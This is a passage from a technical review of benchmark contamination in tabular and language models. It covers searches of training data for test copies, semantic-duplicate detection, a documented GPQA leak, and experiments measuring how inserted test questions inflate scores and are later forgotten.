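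### FlexTab's search for copies

Developers who hold the training files can search them more thoroughly. In *FlexTab*, Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of a tabular model they built at the software company SAP. They trained the model on about 300,000 tables from public sources and evaluated it on 158 classification and regression tables. Outsiders cannot repeat the search because the training collection is proprietary.

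They first looked for exact copies of rows. They turned every cell into text and used a hash function h to convert each text into a 64-bit number. The fingerprint of a row r with C cells is the sum of these numbers:

$$F(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{C} h(r_j) \bmod 2^{64}$$

A row's fingerprint is a sum, so rearranging or renaming the columns does not change it. Polewczyk and colleagues flagged a test table if at least 10% of its rows had fingerprints matching those of a single training table with the same number of columns. This identified 8 of the 158 test tables. Small changes defeat the method. If one copy has 3 and the other has 3.0, the texts differ and so do the fingerprints. Dropping a column also changes the fingerprints.

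For copies with such changes, they used Armadillo, a neural network that represents each table as a list of numbers and estimates how much two tables overlap from the similarity of their lists. It estimated that almost every test table overlapped by more than half with at least one training table, but many of these pairs turned out to be unrelated. Large tables of numbers often share many cell values by chance, for example when both are full of zeros and ones, and Armadillo gave such pairs high scores.

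Polewczyk and colleagues passed the three closest matches for each test table to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then checked by hand every pair that the agent accepted. They confirmed 48 pairs involving 25 test tables, including the 8 that the first search had found with exact fingerprints. In nine of the pairs, the training table lacked the column that models are tested on. The true number of overlapping test tables may be higher than 25, since the agent could have wrongly rejected some pairs and a real copy could have ranked below third.

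To see whether the overlap had helped FlexTab, they compared it with TabPFNv2.6, which trained only on generated tables. They used only two mostly numerical benchmarks, which contained most of the overlap. FlexTab's median score was 0.2% below TabPFNv2.6's on the clean tables and 0.3% below on the overlapping ones, so there was no sign of a general advantage. The two groups of tables did differ at the extremes, so the overlap may have affected results on individual tables.

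Polewczyk and colleagues report about 30 million steps in the main training run and 300,000 tables, which averages at least 100 steps per table. This casts doubt on their view that the model had little opportunity to memorise because it trained on each table only a few times. They argue more convincingly that the model rarely practised the exact task in the test, because each step used a random selection of rows and columns and a random column as the answer.

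### The filters for Real-TabPFN

Garg and colleagues tried to remove overlap before training. They chose their real tables from OpenML and Kaggle and checked them against the 29 test tables, which also came from OpenML, in five steps:

1. They considered only tables with more than 10,000 rows, because every test table had fewer.
2. They compared identification numbers, names, and numbers of rows and columns.
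3. They compared the names of the columns, to find tables with the same structure.
4. They computed hashes of rows and of columns and looked for matches.
5. They read the descriptions of the datasets to make sure that no training table shared a source with a test table or contained a sample of it.

Garg and colleagues excluded any table that failed a check. The size rule removes complete copies with little effort, but only the later steps can detect when a test table is a small sample of a much larger one. Reading descriptions by hand limits how many tables a developer can use, so the team kept its collection small and did not add the thousands of web tables it had tried separately.

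They also trained versions on tables from a single source. Kaggle tables alone raised the average score by 0.015, and OpenML tables alone raised it by 0.019. Since the test tables came from OpenML, undetected copies of them were more likely to be among the OpenML training tables. The gain from Kaggle alone therefore suggests that the improvement did not depend on leaks, although Kaggle also hosts copies of datasets from other repositories.

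For the next version, Real-TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs used 43 real tables and extended the comparison to its internal benchmarks, its validation tables and TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It again compared identifiers, column structure and hashes of rows and columns, and inspected the descriptions by hand. Some TabArena tables have up to 100,000 training rows, so the old size limit alone would not have separated training tables from test tables.

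### Looking for a gain in credit-risk data

A filter of this kind protects only the benchmarks its designers had in mind. Baesens and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared 33 methods for predicting loan defaults on 14 datasets. The developers of Real-TabPFN and TabDPT had removed overlaps with their own test tables, but they could not have known which datasets a later study would use.

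Baesens and colleagues compared their datasets with the published lists of training tables by name, source, target column and size, and found three overlaps. Real-TabPFN was trained on the full version of a vehicle loan dataset. TabDPT was trained on smaller versions of two others, a Taiwanese credit card dataset and Give Me Some Credit, which appeared in TabDPT's list under a generic name. German Credit, a very common benchmark dataset, was not in TabDPT's training data because it belonged to one of the collections that TabDPT's developers had filtered out.

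The vehicle loan data allows the best comparison, because Real-TabPFN and TabPFNv2 have the same design and the same earlier training. Real-TabPFN scored an AUC of 0.6277 and TabPFNv2 scored 0.6279, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not. On the other 13 datasets, the difference ranged from 0.0017 in TabPFNv2's favour to 0.0013 in Real-TabPFN's, so the vehicle loan result was not unusual. Real-TabPFN's extra training took 20,000 steps, each on one table, or about 280 steps per table if the tables came up equally often. Repetition alone was evidently not enough to produce a visible gain, perhaps because Garg and colleagues used a very low learning rate and penalised large changes to the model.

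TabDPT did no better on its two overlapping datasets either. Its average rank among the 33 methods was 13.0 on those two and 12.5 on the other 12. Baesens and colleagues say the overlaps are too few to rule out an effect. They also point out that neither affected model was among the top three, but this is weaker evidence, since a score can be inflated and still be low.

### Language models that remember public tables

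General language models can learn a public table as they learn any other text, including its column names and the order of its rows. Bordt, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. In their header test, they gave a model the beginning of a dataset and asked it to continue. One prompt, from the US census dataset Adult, stopped mid-word in the third row. The model completed the word and the row, then continued with the next person's row, including a six-digit census weight that nobody could work out from the other columns.

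Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables, including all of the Iris and Wine datasets from the UCI repository. When the researchers altered the datasets to make recall harder, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. This drop is more direct evidence of inflation than the models' ability to reproduce rows, although the alterations may also have made the tasks harder in other ways.

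A model may have learned much about a table without being able to reproduce its rows. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, repeated the earlier tests on six newer open-weight models. None completed any row of Adult correctly in 250 attempts. On Iris, one model completed 182 rows correctly and another only 5, but the tests set no threshold for how many correct rows would indicate contamination.

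Silvestri and colleagues therefore gave models multiple-choice questions instead of asking them to recite the data. In one type, they hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and offered five sets of values to fill the gaps. In the other, they showed five complete rows, only one of which was in the dataset. They favoured rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess. They counted a model as contaminated if it did better than random guessing by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

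They also asked the questions about altered versions of each dataset:

- In one version, they drew the values of each column independently, which kept the column's frequencies but broke up the rows.
- In another, they exchanged values within each column, for example by replacing every occurrence of one category with another.
- In a third, they replaced the column names and categories with codes, so that the words no longer gave any clues.

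All six models tested showed contamination on Adult and on Titanic, a list of the ship's passengers. Five showed it on a credit card dataset and four on Iris. The method found no contamination on four other public datasets or on an artificial one that Silvestri and colleagues made as a control. Larger models generally gave stronger signals.

Beating random guesses is weak evidence that a model is contaminated. Anyone can tell that a person listed in the census as a husband is probably male, without having read the dataset. On Titanic, accuracy fell when the researchers exchanged the values or replaced them with codes, which they interpret as evidence that the models knew the original data. But these changes would also remove the benefit of ordinary knowledge about people and ships. Some models also beat stronger baselines that used the frequencies in the dataset. This makes guessing from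 those frequencies a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ordinary knowledge, such as that husbands are usually male, because the baselines don't include it.

A negative result is also uncertain. The method found no contamination for Mushroom, a dataset public for decades, but Silvestri and colleagues say the test may not be sensitive enough to detect it. They did not measure how much contamination raises a model's score when it predicts the answer column. In their view, contamination matters even if the score does not change, because readers can no longer assume that the test examples were new to the model.

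## Searching disclosed text corpora for test questions

For the few language models with published training data, anyone can search the text for test questions. The quickest method is to look for shared strings of words, and most developers who report a check use some form of it. Searching by meaning turns up far more, even in data that the developers had already filtered, but much of it is hard to tell apart from ordinary teaching material.

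### How test questions reach a corpus

Some test questions were on the web before a benchmark included them. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition whose problems and solutions are online, and SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from GitHub. Other questions spread from the benchmark to the web. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked up questions from 24 benchmarks in web text and examined the pages that matched. They found material that borrowed from GSM8K, and papers and blog posts that quoted questions as examples, including some from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

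*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. After that, restricting access to the original no longer keeps the questions out of a crawl.

Test questions can also enter training data less visibly, through datasets built from other datasets. In *OpenDataArena* (2025), researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory traced the sources of 70 popular datasets for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Language-model agents read each dataset's description and any linked papers, blogs and code, and listed the datasets it was made from. The agents repeated the process for each source, and experts checked the links the agents were unsure about. The resulting network contained 411 datasets and 941 links between them. In mathematics, the chains averaged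 about five steps, and the longest had 11.

Many of these links are harmless. GSM8K, for example, has a portion meant for training. But one popular collection, Big-Math-RL-Verified, included Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, and another, DeepCoder-Preview, included a version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems.

Some of the same researchers later measured how much had leaked. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) found leaks from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. Big-Math-RL-Verified contained 58% of Omni-MATH, and DeepScaleR-Preview contained 79%. Caco-1.3M does not list Omni-MATH among its sources, but it drew on both datasets and so inherited 38% of the benchmark. To notice this, its users would have had to check the documentation of its source datasets as well as its own.

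Tracing a dataset's ancestry works even when questions have been reworded, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover a source that the dataset's creators did not record. Comparing the contents avoids this problem. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) compares common benchmarks with datasets for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. It reports widespread leaks, often of problems that differ from the original only in formatting.

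Developers use these datasets mainly in post-training. The datasets can also enter pretraining, because some developers add such data in the later phases and because web crawlers copy public files.

### Matching shared word sequences

The standard search divides a test question into overlapping sequences of words and looks for each one in the training data. Suppose the question is "Maria buys four pens at two euros each. How much does she pay?" Its 13 words form nine five-word sequences, starting with "Maria buys four pens at". The table shows how four possible training texts would score.

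| Training text | Sequences found | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| The same, but ending "What does she pay?" | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| The same, but with "three euros" | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| "Four pens cost two euros apiece. What is Maria's bill?" | 0 of 9 | 0% |

The second and third texts score the same, although the second reveals the answer if a solution follows it and the third has a different answer. The fourth scores zero even though it is the same problem.

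Real searches use longer sequences. OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also use 50 characters, with a new string starting at each word. If S is the set of strings in a question, its overlap is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ that occur anywhere in the corpus}}{\text{number of strings in } S}$$

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The strings do not have to come from the same page, so a question made of stock phrases could in principle count as dirty even if nobody had ever posted it.

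Very short questions can match by accident. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, turned up in an unrelated dialogue. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the flagged questions, and it classed only 1% to 3% as accidental matches. Missed matches are probably the greater problem, since the search requires identical capitalization and punctuation.

### Clean and dirty scores since GPT-3

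To estimate how much dirty questions raised a score, developers have compared a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean questions alone. If a fraction f of the questions is dirty, the difference is

$$\text{estimated gain} = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}} = f\,(S_{\text{dirty}} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

where each S is the average score on that group of questions. The estimate treats the two groups as equally difficult, which they may not be.

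In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI compared the model's score on each benchmark with its score on only the questions that the search had not flagged. The search flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but leaving out flagged questions usually made little difference to the score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it flagged 29% of the questions, and the score without them was 3 percentage points lower. OpenAI concluded that either the search had flagged far too much or contamination had little effect. In one task, the model had to remove stray symbols from words, and the search produced many false matches because it ignored those symbols.

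Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) allowed small differences within a matching sequence and required a consistent pattern across several groups of questions before counting an effect. HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU met this standard. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), the largest Llama 2 model scored 7.4 points higher on dirty HellaSwag questions than on the others. Only 8.4% of the questions were dirty, so by the formula the whole score rose by about 0.6 points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) lists estimates of 0.9 to 3.1 points for the same model on HellaSwag and MMLU, depending partly on the threshold for overlap.

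In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta searched its training data for eight-token sequences from test questions (a token is a word or part of a word) and used the matches to estimate how much contamination raised benchmark scores. For some benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the search flagged too many questions to allow a useful estimate. Almost any very large corpus contains common eight-token sequences, so as training data grows, the method needs longer sequences or a higher threshold for flagging a question. Both changes make it miss more altered copies.

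### Overlap rates in web crawls

Xu and colleagues greatly reduced the storage needed for these searches by compressing the index to 44% of the size of the text. A person can search 46 terabytes of text for a string within seconds. The group also runs a public monitor, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which lists the share of dirty questions in each benchmark. The table gives its figures for the Pile (a training corpus from 2020), DCLM-baseline (a larger corpus of selected web pages), and six 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web).

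| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Lowest and highest of six 2025 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 28.4% | 9.0% to 13.5% |
| SQuAD | 2.8% | 40.1% | 1.5% to 33.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% to 74.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% to 40.0% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| MBPP | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% to 1.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for GSM8K rises from 0.7% in one crawl to 74.2% in the next, then falls to 7.3%. A single site with a full copy of the test could cause this, so how much of the test is in a developer's training data may depend on which crawls the developer used. The figures for AIME 2024 are based on only 30 questions, so 40% is 12 questions.

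In DCLM-baseline, 83% of dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, compared with 58% in the first 2025 crawl. For reading tests such as SQuAD, however, the search matches the passage rather than the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a dirty rate of 40% means that the corpus contains many of the articles, which is a much weaker form of exposure.

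Xu and colleagues regard the rates as a strong signal that recent scores may be too high. The rates support concern about MMLU, but they don't show what any particular model was trained on, because developers filter web text before training and some remove test questions. The near-zero rates for programming tests are also inconclusive, because two correct solutions to the same task may not share any 50-character string.

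### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such cases in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers have made that data public. They examined a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. Olmo's developers had already filtered for overlap with benchmarks.

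The search used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, much as Armadillo does for overlapping tables. For a test item with list u and a training item with list v, the similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction. Computing the lists took two days on eight high-end processors.

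Two texts can be highly similar just because they share a topic, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge the closest candidates. For each test item, the model examined up to 100 candidates from each of five training datasets. It marked a pair as duplicates if the training item posed the same task, posed a more general task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. A stronger model then rechecked the marked pairs.

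By this measure, every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. So did 75.9% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The exact search had found at most 1.8% of MBPP in any corpus in the monitor.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered identical or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

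Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but this does not quite follow. A problem counts as contaminated if the judge accepts even one of its candidates, so small errors add up. The judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance among 100 unrelated candidates would be

$$1 - 0.955^{100} \approx 0.99$$

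The second model should have removed many of these errors. A better reason to trust the MBPP result is that the closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. For Codeforces, the figure was only 28%, so the 76% depends much more on the judge's accuracy on lower-ranked matches.

The duplicates also vary a great deal in how close they are. The next table gives the main types.

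| Type of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| More general task that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any substring of a string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, and the same textbook method solves both. Another MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and the judge matched it with one line of code in a C-like language. That line gives the wrong volume because integer division rounds 4/3 down to 1.

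Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs, including those that the developers of GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 have described. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs, and none removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. They missed the rest because they detect shared text, which most of the pairs do not have.

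Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, along with their solutions. For larger puzzles, the share was at least 70%. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since corrected the data. The score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. An earlier training stage without any copies had raised the score by more, from 18% to 28.4%, so some of the later gain could be ordinary improvement.

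### Gains on questions outside the training data

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on either exact copies or artificial semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries with two suspects, they made semantic duplicates by having a language model write a new story around the logic of each mystery. Each benchmark also had a control, a different test of supposedly similar skills. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

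| Benchmark | Training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
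| MBPP | New Python solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had, so it cannot simply have memorised the answers. But training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised its score by 17 points on that half and only 2 on the other. Training on semantic duplicates raised its score on unseen MBPP problems by 7 points, which is about twice the standard error of either score, so chance could account for some or all of the gain. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

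The MuSR training data also contained reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that solves 91.6% of the mysteries. When the researchers used reasoning by a weaker model instead, accuracy rose to about 82% rather than 87%. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning how a better model works through a mystery.

A second experiment tried to reproduce a realistic amount of exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They put four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 examples and trained three base models on the set ten times. Accuracy on the unseen mysteries was higher than that of models trained on a clean set, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

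The gains are substantial, but the description "realistic" is questionable. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, and the model trained on all of them ten times. The rate comes from the simplest programming test in the study, whose problems closely resemble introductory course exercises. For Olmo 3, about half of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth rounds.

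### Contamination or ordinary learning

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The MuSR results fit this description, but the control was too weak to confirm it. Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on the control both before and after, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have been visible. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. On MBPP, where the control was another programming test, semantic duplicates raised the control score by 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning of Python.

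The researchers also trained the model on texts that the embedding search rated close to the test items but that were not duplicates, and its scores did not clearly improve. They infer that duplication matters, not just similarity of topic. For MuSR, this inference is weak because the closest texts in the corpus were not murder mysteries. A better comparison would have used new mysteries in the same style with different logic. If those had raised the score as much as the duplicates did, the improvement would have come from practice with that type of puzzle. This would match the earlier finding that newer models do better on MMLU partly because they have practised multiple-choice questions.

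A duplicate that paraphrases a test question and includes its solution is contamination by most definitions, but one that poses a different problem using the same textbook algorithm is much harder to object to. Students are expected to use algorithms they have learned when they take an exam, and a developer who removed every such example would remove much of the material that teaches programming. This second type makes up 63% of the Codeforces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates, so the headline rates overstate how much of the two tests had leaked in the usual sense.

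Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training, in which case a high score on a familiar type of problem is useful information. But the score is still poor evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar types.

### How GPQA entered the training data of Soofi S

Soofi S is an open German-English model by a publicly funded German consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) discloses that the model's training data contained paraphrased GPQA questions, in English and in machine-translated German. The team had deliberately included paraphrases of the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, which is a form of tuning towards benchmarks but should not have exposed any test questions.

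GPQA has no training portion, but its creators published all the questions as a single file group, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The team's software selected data by label, so it took the whole test. After release, outsiders examining the published dataset noticed the questions. The team then found it had made the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, but it had not used any of them to evaluate the model.

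The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout the second of three pretraining phases, when the model trained on this data, and had seen nothing unusual. The score on GPQA-Diamond, the subset most developers report, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9.0. The leaked questions were a small fraction of the data, so any inflation built up slowly and looked like the progress the team hoped for. Nobody can tell how much of the 11-point rise was inflation, because no version of the model was trained without the questions.

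Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for every model they compared. They published a corrected dataset and replaced the selection by label with a list of approved data for each benchmark. They also now search the final training mixture for word sequences from their evaluation tests. The approved list addresses the cause of the leak, but the search is less likely to catch a similar one, because the leaked questions were paraphrases and translations.

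### False alarms in medical images

A similarity search can also report overlap where there are no copies. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, examined tests in which a model answers questions about medical images. They compared the test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a collection that developers often use for training. They set the threshold for a match so that only 1% of the figures in the collection matched another figure.

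On SLAKE, one of the tests, 19.8% of the images passed the threshold with the first embedding model and 4.2% with a second. The researchers looked at all 20 images that at least one model had flagged and found at most one possible duplicate. The other 19 had been matched to images of the same type and view, such as a chest X-ray from the front, but of different patients. None of the 2,000 paintings used as a control passed with either model, but this was too easy a check of the method because paintings look nothing like X-rays.

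The flagged images did not noticeably help the models either. Some models assigned the correct answer a slightly higher probability on these images, and others a slightly lower one. The differences were about as small for BLIP-2, an older general model with no known training on medical questions.

BLIP-2 also exposed a problem with two other detectors, which look for questions that are unusually easy for one model compared with others. On SLAKE, one of these detectors flagged about 24% of the questions for two models, which at first suggested that both had trained on the test. But when the researchers added BLIP-2, the detector flagged about 20% of the questions for that model too. The likely cause is that models generally assign different probabilities to short medical answers, whether or not they have trained on them.

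One result still held after the comparison with BLIP-2. On a public copy of another test, OmniMedVQA, all five other models, but not BLIP-2, gave a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in random orders. That copy has only one data split, labeled "train".

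## How much repeated exposure raises a score

Controlled experiments provide a comparison that Soofi S's developers lacked, since they had no version of the model trained without the leaked GPQA questions. Researchers insert test questions into pretraining data a known number of times, train a model, and compare its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar questions they withheld. In these experiments, four copies of a question have raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 20 percentage points.

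### Inserting questions into pretraining data

In *Data Contamination* (2022), Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of labelled test examples. They measured how well the model had stored the labels (memorisation) and how much this raised its test score (exploitation). In one run with SST-5, a sentiment test, memorisation was 15% but exploitation was below 1%, which shows that a model can store test answers without scoring noticeably higher.

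Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, ran a much larger set of experiments. They pretrained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and divided them into groups with the same mixture of benchmarks. One group of 10,000 questions never entered the training data. The researchers inserted the other questions with their correct answers at random positions, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times each. The gain from k copies is

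$$\text{gain}(k) = A_k - A_0$$

where A_k is the accuracy on questions inserted k times and A_0 the accuracy on withheld questions.

This calculation goes wrong if an inserted question reveals the answer to a withheld one. The researchers found such pairs in all the benchmarks they used. PIQA, for example, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door". They removed near-duplicates with a filter strict enough to discard almost a third of MMLU. As a check, they compared a heavily contaminated model with a clean one on questions neither had trained on. The contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, so the inserted questions had not noticeably helped with the withheld ones.

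The next table gives the percentages of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind recommended this ratio in its Chinchilla study as the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | Withheld | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
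| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |

(The heading in the original table is 32 copies, but the description of the method gives 36.)

For the 774-million-parameter model, four copies of each question raised accuracy from 49.16% to 64.76%. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy on withheld questions by only about 3 points, so a leak of this kind could easily put a smaller model above a larger one on a leaderboard. Inserting 10,000 questions once adds only about half a million tokens to this model's 15.5 billion training tokens, or 0.003%.

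Bordt and colleagues suggest that even one copy might raise a score by up to 3 points, but this is an extrapolation. In preliminary runs, one copy often made a difference of 1 or 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Model size and the amount of other data

Larger models gained more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the benchmark data raised accuracy by 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Training on more data reduced the gain. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but produced no detectable gain at 15 times that amount.

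When model size and training data grew together, as in the table, the gain from four copies rose from 6 points to about 16 and then levelled off. The gain from 144 copies fell from 54 points to 43, but only because every model already scored close to 100% on those questions, while the larger models scored higher on the withheld ones. The same ceiling limits inflation in strong models, since a model that would score 90% on a clean test can gain at most 10 points.

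Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, confirmed the effects of model size and training data using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted each text a random number of times, from 0 to 256, and trained a matching model with no insertions. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the factual-knowledge test PopQA.

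Comparing the matching models also showed that leaked questions mostly did not improve performance on the rest of the benchmark, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, which asks the model to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two options, contaminated models did worse on questions they had not trained on.

Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions as completed sentences and others in multiple-choice form. When they tested a question in the other format, accuracy was lower than on questions the model had never seen. For questions inserted as multiple choice and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Changing the test format can therefore turn an inflated score into one that is too low.

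### Forgetting after exposure

In most of these runs, the copies were spread throughout training. To test what happens when exposure stops, Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on one Chinchilla amount of clean data, inserted all the copies during the second, and then continued with clean data. Every group of inserted questions still had an advantage after one further Chinchilla amount, but none did after five, including the questions inserted 144 times.

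When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens of clean data instead of using new data, the advantage shrank at first but then settled above zero.

They repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, starting from a partly trained version. Training on four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised accuracy by 17 points on average. The researchers then continued normal training for 25,000 steps, 13% of what remained, and 87% of the gain disappeared. They could no longer detect any inflation on WinoGrande or ARC-Easy, but about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

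Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step of training. If γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment and can differ from step to step, and λ the strength of the decay, the fraction of an adjustment made at step s that is left at a later step t is

$$f(s,t) = (1-\lambda\gamma_{s+1})\,(1-\lambda\gamma_{s+2})\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_{t})$$

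With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% of an adjustment is left after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious estimate for models they could not afford to train. They conclude that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and that Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model in that series, had probably forgotten the data from the first 10%. These estimates are rough, and an early adjustment also influences all the later ones, which can preserve its effect after the original has decayed.

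*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the contamination experiment with the newer OLMo-2 design. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount, with copies of the benchmark data spread throughout. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point and 144 copies by 19. The effect was larger in larger models, which had up to 2.7 billion parameters.

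Unlike in the earlier study, questions inserted 144 times early in training still had a detectable advantage after five times the Chinchilla amount of clean data. Questions inserted four times did too, but those inserted 12 or 36 times did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed slightly in difficulty, and a similar imbalance could explain the 1-point gain from four copies.

The two other studies disagree about when exposure has the greatest effect. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts during different quarters of training. A model exposed only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one exposed only in the last quarter retained more than a model exposed throughout. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies happened to be spread evenly through training, ahead of those whose copies fell mostly near the end. The results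 may differ because Wei and colleagues packed every copy into the final quarter, whereas Bordt and colleagues placed all copies at random, which left them less crowded.

### Leaked solutions to MATH problems

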